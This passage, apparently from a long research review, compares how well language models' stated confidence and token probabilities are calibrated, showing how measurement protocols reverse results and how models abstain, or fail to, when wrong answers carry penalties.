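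Good calibration on LifeEval did not carry over to logic. On the LSAT puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 81% confidence and was right 42% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, stated 97% and was right 97% of the time. The o3 model was also right 97% of the time but stated only 82%. Whether a model can solve the puzzles therefore predicts its calibration here better than whether it is a reasoning or chat model. These results cover only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those for which every model gave a usable reply.

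Michael and colleagues planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities, and could do so for GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models. The two signals had similar ECE values, though stated confidence usually had a slightly lower one. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. Michael and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison, because the models reasoned before answering, which inflates the token probability of whatever answer the reasoning reached.

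## How the measuring protocol changes the result

The studies so far measured token-side confidence in different ways. Tian and colleagues counted repeated samples, Kumar and colleagues divided the probability of one option by the total for all options, and Michael and colleagues read the probability after the model had written out its reasoning. Some of the disagreement between their results may therefore come from the methods rather than the models. Kim and Kang tested how much the method matters by keeping a model's answers and stated confidence fixed and changing only how they read the token probability.

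### Same answers, different prompts

The study tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU (a large collection of exam questions), for a total of 20 combinations of model and question set. SciQ and MMLU are normally multiple-choice, but here the models had to write the answers themselves.

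The stated confidence came from one prompt, which asked for an answer on a line beginning "Guess:" and a probability on a line beginning "Probability:". The token probability came from placing the same answer in three contexts: after the bare question, in the "Answer:" slot of a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and in the "Guess:" slot of the confidence prompt.

Kim and Kang subtract the ECE of the token probability from the ECE of the stated confidence, so a negative gap means that stated confidence is better calibrated. Suppose stated confidence has an ECE of 0.20, and token probability has an ECE of 0.30 when measured after the bare question and 0.15 when measured in the "Guess:" slot. Measuring in the slot instead of after the bare question moves the gap from −0.10 to +0.05, which makes token probability the better calibrated signal even though the answers and stated confidence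 are the same.

On SciQ with Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-3-8B, stated confidence had the lower ECE when the token probability came from the bare question, but token probability had the lower ECE when it came from the "Guess:" slot. The table shows the average range of the gap within a combination, and the number of the 20 combinations in which the protocols disagreed about which signal was better.

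| What varies | Protocols | Range of ECE gap | Disagreements (ECE) | Range of AUROC gap | Disagreements (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 3 | 0.292 | 8 | 0.219 | 14 |
| Context and way of combining token probabilities | 6 | 0.336 | 9 | 0.230 | 17 |
| Both, and which answer is scored | 12 | 0.405 | 10 | 0.301 | 18 |

These ranges are point estimates, so they partly reflect noise, and a small gap can change sign by chance. For comparison, the average size of the gap in the bare context was 0.304 for ECE and 0.145 for AUROC. Changing only the context therefore moves the result about as much as the gap researchers are trying to measure.

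The disagreements about AUROC are more serious because they mean that the context changes the ranking of the answers, which rescaling can't undo. Kim and Kang checked this with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with a fitted value and can follow any curve that never falls. After this correction, the token probability had an average Brier score of 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the "Guess:" slot, so it was still more informative in the slot.

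A correction fitted in one context also failed in the other. Applying the curve fitted in the bare context to the "Guess:" slot raised the Brier score by 0.149 on average, and the reverse raised it by 0.124. Both resulting scores were about 0.32, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would score. A simpler S-shaped correction raised the score by only 0.049 in one direction. Anyone who calibrates a model's token probabilities and later adds a request for confidence to the prompt should therefore fit the correction again.

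The method of calculating ECE hardly affected the results. Three estimators that don't use bins changed the gap by 0.004 to 0.027 on average, and the number of reversals between the bare question and the "Guess:" slot stayed at 8 when the number of bins changed from 5 to 50.

### Position, wording and the scored answer

An earlier version of the paper, *Asking Is Not Enough*, covered three of the five models and reported a reversal in the opposite direction. On SciQ, Llama-3-8B's token probability was better calibrated than its stated confidence in the bare context (a gap of +0.047), but worse when the token probability came from the confidence prompt (−0.172). This is probably because of where Kim and Kang read the probability. A model that is about to write "Guess:" gives almost no probability to an answer placed directly after the prompt. A token probability that stays near zero has a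 low ECE where most answers are wrong and a high ECE where most are right.

The earlier results fit this explanation. With the confidence prompt, stated confidence did better than token probability for all three models on TriviaQA and SciQ, and worse for all three on TruthfulQA and on MMLU without its options. The two contexts also led the models to expect almost entirely different first tokens. The earlier version's checks on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters show the same pattern, so if the explanation is right, they are weak evidence that context matters as much in larger models.

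The bare-context results in the earlier version don't have this problem. They were close to a tie, with an average gap of −0.029 and stated confidence doing better in 7 of 12 combinations. In the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the ECE of stated confidence was 66% to 93% of the token probability's, whereas Tian and colleagues had often found that stated confidence halved the ECE.

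Two other choices in measuring token probability matter. Using only the first token of the answer, instead of the geometric mean over all its tokens, shifted the gap by 0.11 on average and changed which signal was better in 6 of 24 combinations (half of them with pretrained models). Scoring the reference answer while still grading the model's own answer moved the average gap from −0.029 to +0.083 and changed which signal was better in 9 of 12. This mismatch makes token probabilities look better calibrated than they are. If a model wrongly answers "Lyon" and the reference is "Paris", the low probability of "Paris" gets matched with the fact that "Lyon" is wrong. Kim and Kang keep such comparisons separate because the probability and the grade belong to different answers.

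The researchers did not test whether a model's stated confidence changes when it is given in a later turn instead of along with the answer. In the closest check, they wrote the model's own answer into the "Guess:" slot and let the model fill in only the probability. Average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination, and about 97% of the individual probabilities stayed the same.

Kim and Kang also put other answers into the slot to test what affects the stated confidence. The models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Wording had a larger effect. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and where the main form differed from the first alternative, the main form received 0.152 more confidence, although both were correct. The plausible wrong answer received 0.019 more confidence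 than the correct answer in its alternative form. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

The models did take content into account, giving answers taken from unrelated questions an average confidence of only 0.18. Their stated confidence seems to depend mainly on whether an answer looks like a normal answer to the question, and much less on whether a normal-looking answer is correct.

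### The same answer from the assistant or the user

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with a small and a large model from each of three open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They took four-option questions from MMLU and presented each option in turn as the answer. They put the answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to equally spaced numbers.

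Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared in the assistant's message. Repeating the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced smaller effects in the same direction.

| Method | Rise in confidence, six open models | Rise in ECE, six open models | Rise in confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points |
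| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points |

The averages hide large differences between models. With percentages, the effect was 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model trusts an answer in its own message because it assumes it would otherwise have written something else. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answer. But part of the effect could come from wording, because the percentage question asks about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The models also hadn't chosen most of these answers, since the design placed each of the four options in the assistant's message. The effect also appeared on open-ended questions, however, including arithmetic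 word problems, where percentages were 10 points higher for answers in the assistant's message.

Exactly one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Averaged over the open models, the totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the assistant's message, and from about 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message.

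Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This improves calibration, but mostly by lowering the stated confidence. When confidence was given as a percentage, the ECE fell by 0.179 and average confidence by 0.181. Almost anything that lowers confidence this inflated will improve the ECE. Their plots show no clear separation between right and wrong answers in either version, so the uniform reduction does little to help a user decide which answers to trust.

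In the same study, token probabilities were much better calibrated than stated percentages when the chat-format models rated every option. The average ECE was 0.22 for the probabilities of the answer letters and 0.61 for the stated percentages, and the letter probabilities did better in all six models. However, the design gives them an advantage because the probabilities of the four letters come from one distribution and cannot add up to more than 100%, whereas the models stated each percentage separately and did not have to make the four consistent. A fairer test would ask for all four percentages at once.

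### Raw probabilities, unreadable numbers and misgraded answers

Even when the answer is a single letter, researchers can use its raw probability or normalise it over the options, as Kumar and colleagues did. For example, a model might give 0.30 to "B", 0.10 to the other letters combined and 0.60 to "The", which would begin a full sentence. B then has a raw probability of 0.30 and a normalised probability of 0.75. The raw probability partly reflects how likely the model is to begin its reply with a letter.

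Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how much the prompt matters in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The five tests covered the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), news topics (AG News), school science (ARC-Challenge) and harder exam questions with up to ten options (MMLU-Pro). Each test had five prompts. One was a plain instruction, one put the instruction before the question, one added three solved examples, and one gave no explicit instruction. The fifth changed the output format, which on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro meant asking for step-by-step reasoning. They ran 500 questions for each of the 125 combinations of model, test and prompt.

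Normalising the probabilities changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations. The average change was largest with solved examples (0.247) and smallest with the instruction first (0.085). The largest single change was for Mistral-7B on film reviews with the changed output format, where the ECE fell from 0.891 with raw probabilities to 0.066 with normalised ones. Papers call both quantities token-probability ECE.

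Karmakar and Chatterjee then compared the normalised probability with the confidence that models stated when asked after answering. On MMLU-Pro, stated confidence was worse for every model.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
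| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not change the direction of this result for any of the five models. On the four easier tests, neither signal was consistently better, and the difference in ECE ranged from about −0.32 to +0.30. The token probability was read the same way throughout, so the task itself must be able to change which signal is better.

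Models sometimes also fail to state their confidence as a readable number. With the plain prompt, Mistral-7B gave one for only 0.2% of the film reviews and 0.6% of the news items, although it did so far more often with most other prompts. When this happens, the stated-confidence ECE covers only the few answers that came with a number, while the token-probability ECE covers all of them. Karmakar and Chatterjee leave out combinations where fewer than 80% of the replies contained a readable number.

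Grading errors affect both signals at once, because a model that is rightly 90% confident looks far too confident when its correct answers are marked wrong. With the reasoning prompt, the models usually began their reply with a word like "Let", and a program that looked for the answer at the start marked them wrong. Average measured accuracy on the science questions was 14%, compared with 80% for the other prompts. Searching the same replies for phrases like "Final answer" raised it to 76%, and having the models add a single letter after their reasoning raised it to 81%.

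### What a comparison has to report

The checklist in *Asking Is Not Enough* has four items:

- whether the stated confidence refers to an answer that the model wrote or to one that the prompt supplied;
- which answer receives the token probability, the model's own or the reference;
- how the token probabilities become one number, for example as a geometric mean or by using the first token alone;
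- what text comes before the answer when the researchers read its probability.

Kim and Kang also want researchers to name the ECE estimator they used and explain how they extracted and graded the answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee add that researchers should report the share of readable confidence numbers for each prompt and how they normalised the answer letters. They recommend asking for confidence in at least two ways and keeping the full replies so that others can regrade them.

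Published studies often don't fully report how they took their measurements. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve studies that compare the two kinds of signal and found fifteen distinct methods. All fifteen made clear whose answer the model rated. Of the nine that had to combine several token probabilities, seven explained how. Eleven of the fifteen specified the context, and Kim and Kang inferred it from the method for the other four. Including those four, nine methods read the probability-based signal in a prompt that only asked for an answer, and six in a prompt that also asked about confidence. This choice reversed the result in 8 of 20 combinations. The twelve studies are not a random sample, and one person rated the methods and changed four ratings on a second pass.

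### Can either signal be better in general?

One response is that the published rankings conflict because the protocols differ, and that researchers could still find the best measure if they agreed on one protocol. Several of the reversals come from comparisons that nobody should make, such as grading one answer and scoring another, or treating the probability of an opening "The" as doubt about answer B. Kim and Kang also found that context had a smaller effect when they started from the answer-only prompt with its own slot, and in a multiple-choice test, where the form of the answer is fixed. The MMLU-Pro result also held for five models and two ways of asking.

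Matching doesn't pick out a single protocol. The better signal still changed in 7 of 20 combinations when the token probability was read at the "Guess:" slot instead of the "Answer:" slot, and both are reasonable places to read it. The bare question is closest to how people use a model that never has to state its confidence. The "Guess:" slot puts both signals in the same reply, but the request for confidence may itself alter the token probability. Stated confidence has no neutral protocol either, since the answer being rated has to appear in somebody's message. Even with the protocol fixed, the signal that did better on MMLU-Pro did not consistently do better on the easier tests.

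The evidence therefore counts against any general ranking of stated confidence and token probabilities by calibration, including one based on matched protocols. A comparison can still give a stable and useful result for a given model, task and prompt. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and context could matter less in larger ones. The sensible test for someone building a system is to measure both signals with the exact prompt the system will use, on graded questions of the kind it will face. If that prompt asks for a guess and a probability, and the model's token probabilities are available, a single reply provides both signals.

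## Abstaining when wrong answers carry a penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use their confidence when making decisions, which the comparisons so far do not measure. Its test, RiskEval, tells models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and lets them abstain. The ten models all date from 2025, and many are smaller or faster versions, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

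The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which experts wrote to be extremely hard, GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, which has school arithmetic problems. The prompt called the model "a careful expert test-taker", gave the scoring rule, and asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one scored minus λ, and "ABSTAIN" scored 0. Only the penalty λ changed between runs, and it went as high as 100. At each value of λ, each model received all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions from each of the other two sets.

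A separate model call extracted the decision and the confidence from each reply, and another compared the answer with the correct one. The prompt did not include a decision threshold, so to choose well, the model had to infer from the penalty how confident it needed to be to answer.

### Scoring a decision against stated confidence

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.85 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points. That confidence is below the threshold derived earlier, λ / (1 + λ) = 10/11 ≈ 0.909, so the model should abstain. Answering has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65 points. If the model answers anyway, this lowers its policy consistency, the share of its choices that are best given its stated confidence.

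Regret measures how costly such a choice is. It is the expected value of the best choice minus that of the actual one, here 0 − (−0.65) = 0.65 points. Because regret grows with the penalty, Wang and colleagues divide it by 1 + λ. That gives 0.65/11 = 0.059, which is exactly the distance between 0.85 and the threshold. With c for stated confidence, the general formula is

normalised regret = |c − λ/(1 + λ)| if the model makes the wrong choice, and 0 otherwise.

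Here is the same answer, with a stated confidence of 0.85, at four penalties.

| Penalty | Threshold | Expected value of answering | Best choice | Normalised regret if the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | +0.70 | Answer | 0 |
| 5 | 0.833 | +0.10 | Answer | 0 |
| 10 | 0.909 | −0.65 | Abstain | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.990 | −14.15 | Abstain | 0.140 |

A model that always states 0.85 and always answers would therefore have a policy consistency of 100% at a penalty of 5 and 0% at a penalty of 10. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the two harder question sets, where policy consistency was high up to a penalty of 5 and fell abruptly from 10 onwards. They describe this as a transition into unstable behaviour, but stable behaviour would produce the same drop, because most stated confidences lie in a narrow range that the threshold for answering crosses between those two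 penalties.

Policy consistency and regret both assume that the stated confidence is accurate. A model that always answers with a stated confidence of 1.00 is perfectly consistent and has no regret, even if half its answers are wrong. Wrong answers do lower the average score, which Wang and colleagues divide by 1 + λ to get a normalised utility. For a model that answers everything, this equals its accuracy minus the threshold, so a model that is right 40% of the time at a penalty of 10 gets 0.40 − 0.909 = −0.51, compared with 0 for a model that always abstains.

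### Little change from one penalty to the next

On all three question sets, raising the penalty had almost no effect on how often the models abstained or on their average stated confidence. Wang and colleagues list the stable confidence among the models' failings in their abstract but call it desirable in their appendix. The second view is right, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is correct and so shouldn't change the model's confidence in it. The penalty should instead change how much confidence the model requires before it answers.

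To test whether the models had not realised that they should use their confidence to decide whether to answer, Wang and colleagues explicitly told them to do so, and to respond with "ABSTAIN" if it was not high enough. Abstention, policy consistency and regret all stayed close to their previous values.

The table shows results for seven of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The last two columns show the results when a simple program decides whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold.

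| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Utility, model decides | Utility, stated confidence decides | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 | +0.685 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 | +0.577 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 | +0.450 |
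| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 | +0.347 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.373 | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 | +0.567 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.935 | 0.816 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 | +0.421 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.847 | 0.726 | 0.619 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 | +0.313 |

Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest regret of the ten models and GPT-5-nano the highest, yet GPT-5-nano lost fewer points. Qwen stated such high confidence that answering looked nearly justified, which lowered its regret without improving its answers.

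Wang and colleagues write that the models almost never abstained at high penalties, but that may not be true of every model. If GPT-5-mini had answered every HLE question, a utility of −0.537 would mean it was right about 37% to 45% of the time. Its average confidence was 0.67, so an accuracy that high would fit its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.58 only if it was mostly wrong when confident and mostly right when not. More likely, its accuracy was much lower and it declined a fair number of questions. This doesn't affect the main result, which is that abstention changed little with the penalty.

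How often a model abstains also depends heavily on how the prompt offers abstention. RiskEval's basic prompt asked for a "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule. The prompt in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) listed answering and refusing as numbered options. The frontier models in that study refused more as the penalty grew but still deviated from the score-maximising choices, according to Moon (2026) in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

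In Moon's own experiments on small open models, adding a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. RiskEval's low abstention may therefore come partly from the wording of its prompts. Wording is a weaker explanation for why its models didn't respond to the penalty, since Moon's models abstained often and still barely responded to the threshold.

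Stated confidence is still related to what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that it helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after allowing for token probabilities. Models' decisions also follow their stated confidence in the contract experiments discussed later. RiskEval tests whether a model's confidence cut-off for answering changes with the penalty. A model can abstain mainly on its least confident answers and still use the same cut-off at a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 100.

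### Inflated confidence or a missing threshold

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. On HLE, it is hard to argue that the ten models knew how uncertain they were. Their ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and their Brier scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. All ten would have had a better Brier score, 0.25, if they had stated 0.5 every time. Gemma-3n stated an average confidence of 88%, although its utility implies that it was right on no more than about 13% of the questions it answered.

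A model can lose points because its stated confidence is inaccurate or because it doesn't act on that confidence. At a penalty of 10, a model that states 0.95 and answers has acted consistently with its confidence. If such answers are right only 40% of the time, the stated confidence is too high. A model that states 0.85 and answers at the same penalty has failed to apply the threshold, whether or not 0.85 is accurate.

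Using the stated confidence to decide whether to answer corrects the model's failure to apply the threshold, but not its inflated confidence. The gain in the table is therefore the score the model lost by not applying the threshold. Any remaining loss comes from inflated confidence, because calibrated confidence with the right threshold cannot give a negative expected score.

By this measure, failing to apply the threshold lowered utility on HLE more than inflated confidence did. Across the ten models, average utility was −0.73 when the models chose whether to answer and −0.19 when the threshold was applied to their stated confidence, so about three quarters of the loss disappeared, and nearly all of it did for GPT-5-nano. Inflated confidence accounted for more of the loss only in Gemini-2.5-Flash, where it contributed 0.462 of the total 0.775.

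Even so, all ten models had negative utility at penalties of 10 and above, so someone using them on HLE would have done better to ignore their stated confidence and have them abstain on every question. Only Gemini-3-Flash had a positive average utility across all penalties, including the low ones, and it was just 0.005.

The gains are also limited evidence of self-knowledge, because when most answers are wrong and each error loses at least 10 points, almost any rule that makes a model abstain more will raise its score. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 50%, so the program had it abstain on nearly every question. A fixed confidence of 50% on every question would have done at least as well.

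How some models ranked their answers by confidence is better evidence of self-knowledge. Like Tian and colleagues, Wang and colleagues averaged a model's accuracy as they dropped its least confident answers. If the ranking is random, this average is roughly the model's overall accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.533, while its utility implies an overall accuracy of at most about 0.47. Its confidence was far too high, but it carried some information about which answers were right.

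GPQA Diamond is a fairer test of the paper's claim because several models were reasonably well calibrated on it. The results for three of these models at penalties of 10 and above were as follows.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Utility, model decides | Utility, stated confidence decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.859 | 0.089 | 0.160 | −0.181 | +0.007 |
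| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.826 | 0.070 | 0.160 | −0.107 | +0.002 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.675 | 0.089 | 0.005 | −0.274 | 0.000 |

Wang and colleagues describe a pattern in which GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking stated roughly accurate confidence that was mostly too low to justify answering, but usually answered anyway. The positive utilities look tiny partly because normalisation shrinks the reward for a correct answer to 1/11 of a point at a penalty of 10 and 1/101 at a penalty of 100. GPT-5-nano's zero is less impressive because following its stated confidence would have meant abstaining on practically every question.

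On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, at the same high penalties, GPT-5-nano's own decisions earned a utility of 0.005, compared with 0.002 when its stated confidence determined whether it answered. Its stated confidence averaged 81%, and its policy consistency was only 0.021. A positive score at these penalties requires an accuracy above 90%, so the stated confidence was too low and answering was usually the right choice. Policy consistency can therefore be low because the stated confidence is inaccurate, even when the model's decisions are good.

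The decisions may also follow the models' token probabilities, which Wang and colleagues did not measure in RiskEval. They acknowledge that a model's internal probability could match its decisions better than its stated confidence does, but say that commercial providers restrict access to such data. However, five of the ten models have openly available weights.

This gap matters because token probabilities are often close to 1, especially after written reasoning. At a probability of 0.995, answering has an expected score of 0.995 − 0.005 × 100 = +0.495 points even at a penalty of 100. A model that applied the correct threshold to such probabilities would answer every question at every penalty, so RiskEval could not distinguish it from a model that ignores the penalty. Users would lose as many points with either model, but the first would need better probabilities, while the second would need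 to learn to use the ones it has.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The way developers test their models may explain why a model would answer even when a wrong answer loses 100 points (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With a penalty of 0, guessing always beats abstaining.

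Suppose a test has 100 questions, each worth one point. A model can answer 60 correctly and has a 25% chance of getting each of the other 40 right by guessing. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, its expected score is 70, with 30 wrong answers. Developers who optimise for such scores will favour the model that guesses. With a penalty of 1 point per error, abstaining would still score 60, but the expected score from guessing would fall to 40.

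Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including GPQA and HLE. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which admitting ignorance can score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. They argue that adding a few tests for false answers won't help while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They want the existing benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the required confidence in the instructions.

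They also propose a check for what they call behavioural calibration, which compares a model's accuracy and error rates across several stated thresholds. RiskEval nearly runs this check, but it states only the penalty. The models it tested did not adjust as behavioural calibration requires. Later tests with explicit thresholds had mixed results. Moon notes that in a follow-up by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

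RiskEval's results fit the grading explanation only if training on tests without penalties teaches a model simply to answer, so that the scoring rule in the prompt makes little difference. Kalai and colleagues assume something like this when they write that models are always in "test-taking" mode. A model that had instead learned to maximise whatever score the prompt describes would guess on an ordinary test and abstain at a penalty of 100. RiskEval's results support the first account over the second, at least for these ten models and this wording.

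Wang and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary their training, so their results cannot show that grading caused the models to keep answering despite the penalty. A model might also keep answering because the prompt asks for its best answer, or because it fails to work out from the penalty how confident it should be before answering. Grading also doesn't explain inflated stated confidence, because tests that count only correct answers don't score the stated number and so give a model no direct reason to write 0.9 instead of 0.4.

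A more direct test would train the same model under different penalties and compare the results. Moon describes 2025 work of this kind by Mohamadi and colleagues. Models each trained for one penalty did better at high penalties than an external confidence threshold, while a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Rewards in training can therefore change when a model abstains, but teaching one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt states appears harder.

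## Stated confidence predicts commitment better than correctness

RiskEval left open whether models' decisions follow their stated confidence or their token probabilities. Kumaran measured both signals and a later decision for the same answers. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

### The experiment

Four of the models answered without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. Four wrote out their reasoning first: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode. All of them answered short factual questions from SimpleQA, which Kumaran converted to four options, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro with ten options. The reasoning models also answered hard specialist questions from SuperGPQA, mostly with ten options, and free-form questions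 from HLE. Accuracy across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark ranged from 7% to 94%.

In separate calls, the models answered, rated their confidence in the answer, and decided whether to send it to the user or abstain. Only the last call mentioned abstaining. The models rated their confidence with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and only the non-reasoning models also gave a number from 0 to 100. For reasoning models, the rating and decision calls included the reasoning trace from the first call.

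The standard version of the last prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. A neutral version without this warning reduced GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. With the standard prompt, models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in all 24 combinations, but the difference was only 3 to 26 percentage points. Abstention therefore depends in large part on factors unrelated to whether the model's answer is right.

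### Predicting the decision and predicting correctness

Kumaran calculated the decision–truth gap (AUROC for abstention minus AUROC for correctness) for 46 cells, each a combination of model, benchmark, prompt and confidence scale. The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16, and 43 of the 46 gaps were positive. The average for temperature-scaled token probability, available in 23 cells, was about zero. The cells come from only eight model configurations, so they are weaker evidence than 46 separate experiments, but the result does not depend on one prompt or scale.

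In the non-reasoning models, token probability was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, against roughly 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence on either scale. The table shows both kinds of AUROC under the standard prompt, with stated confidence on the labelled scale. (The values come from a joint analysis and differ from the ranges above by up to 0.03.)

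| Benchmark | Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: abstention | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
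| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-235B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| | Average | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Stated confidence and token probability predicted abstention almost equally well on average. Stated confidence has the larger gap mainly because it is worse at predicting correctness. Under the neutral prompt, it predicted abstention better than token probability, averaging 0.77 against 0.71, but most of that difference came from Gemma 4, which abstained on only 3% to 4% of its answers under that prompt. Token probability's gap was about zero on average, but it was sizeable in two cases, +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

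Token probability and stated confidence still contain different information. When Kumaran used token probability and both stated-confidence scales together to predict correctness, token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation, and the stated scales typically added about 2% that the others did not. For abstention, the signals shared about half of the explained variation, and the better of the two stated scales alone accounted for a median of 34%. Stated confidence was also the weaker signal for correctness in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the earlier study in which it helped predict abstention.

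Answer by answer, the labelled confidence and the token probability had rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.39. The two stated scales, labels and numbers, agreed with each other only a little better, at 0.03 to 0.51. On SimpleQA, Qwen's numbers predicted its abstentions with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for its labels. Part of the difference between the scales is due to how coarsely models use them. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 answered "100" more than 98% of the time, and the averages for the numerical scale exclude its results on that benchmark. But that difference also means that "stated confidence" isn't one well-defined quantity, even within a single model.

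### Reasoning models

For reasoning models, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on HLE (−0.08), where it gave nearly all its ratings at the top of the scale. Some of these estimates are imprecise. For example, only about 20 of GPT-oss's 285 usable HLE answers were right, so the 95% interval for its correctness AUROC runs from 0.44 to 0.74.

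Token probability's advantage in predicting correctness largely disappeared. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven combinations for which token probability was available.

| Model | Benchmark | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SuperGPQA | 0.63 | 0.58 |
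| Gemini 3 Flash | HLE | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | SuperGPQA | 0.64 | 0.56 |

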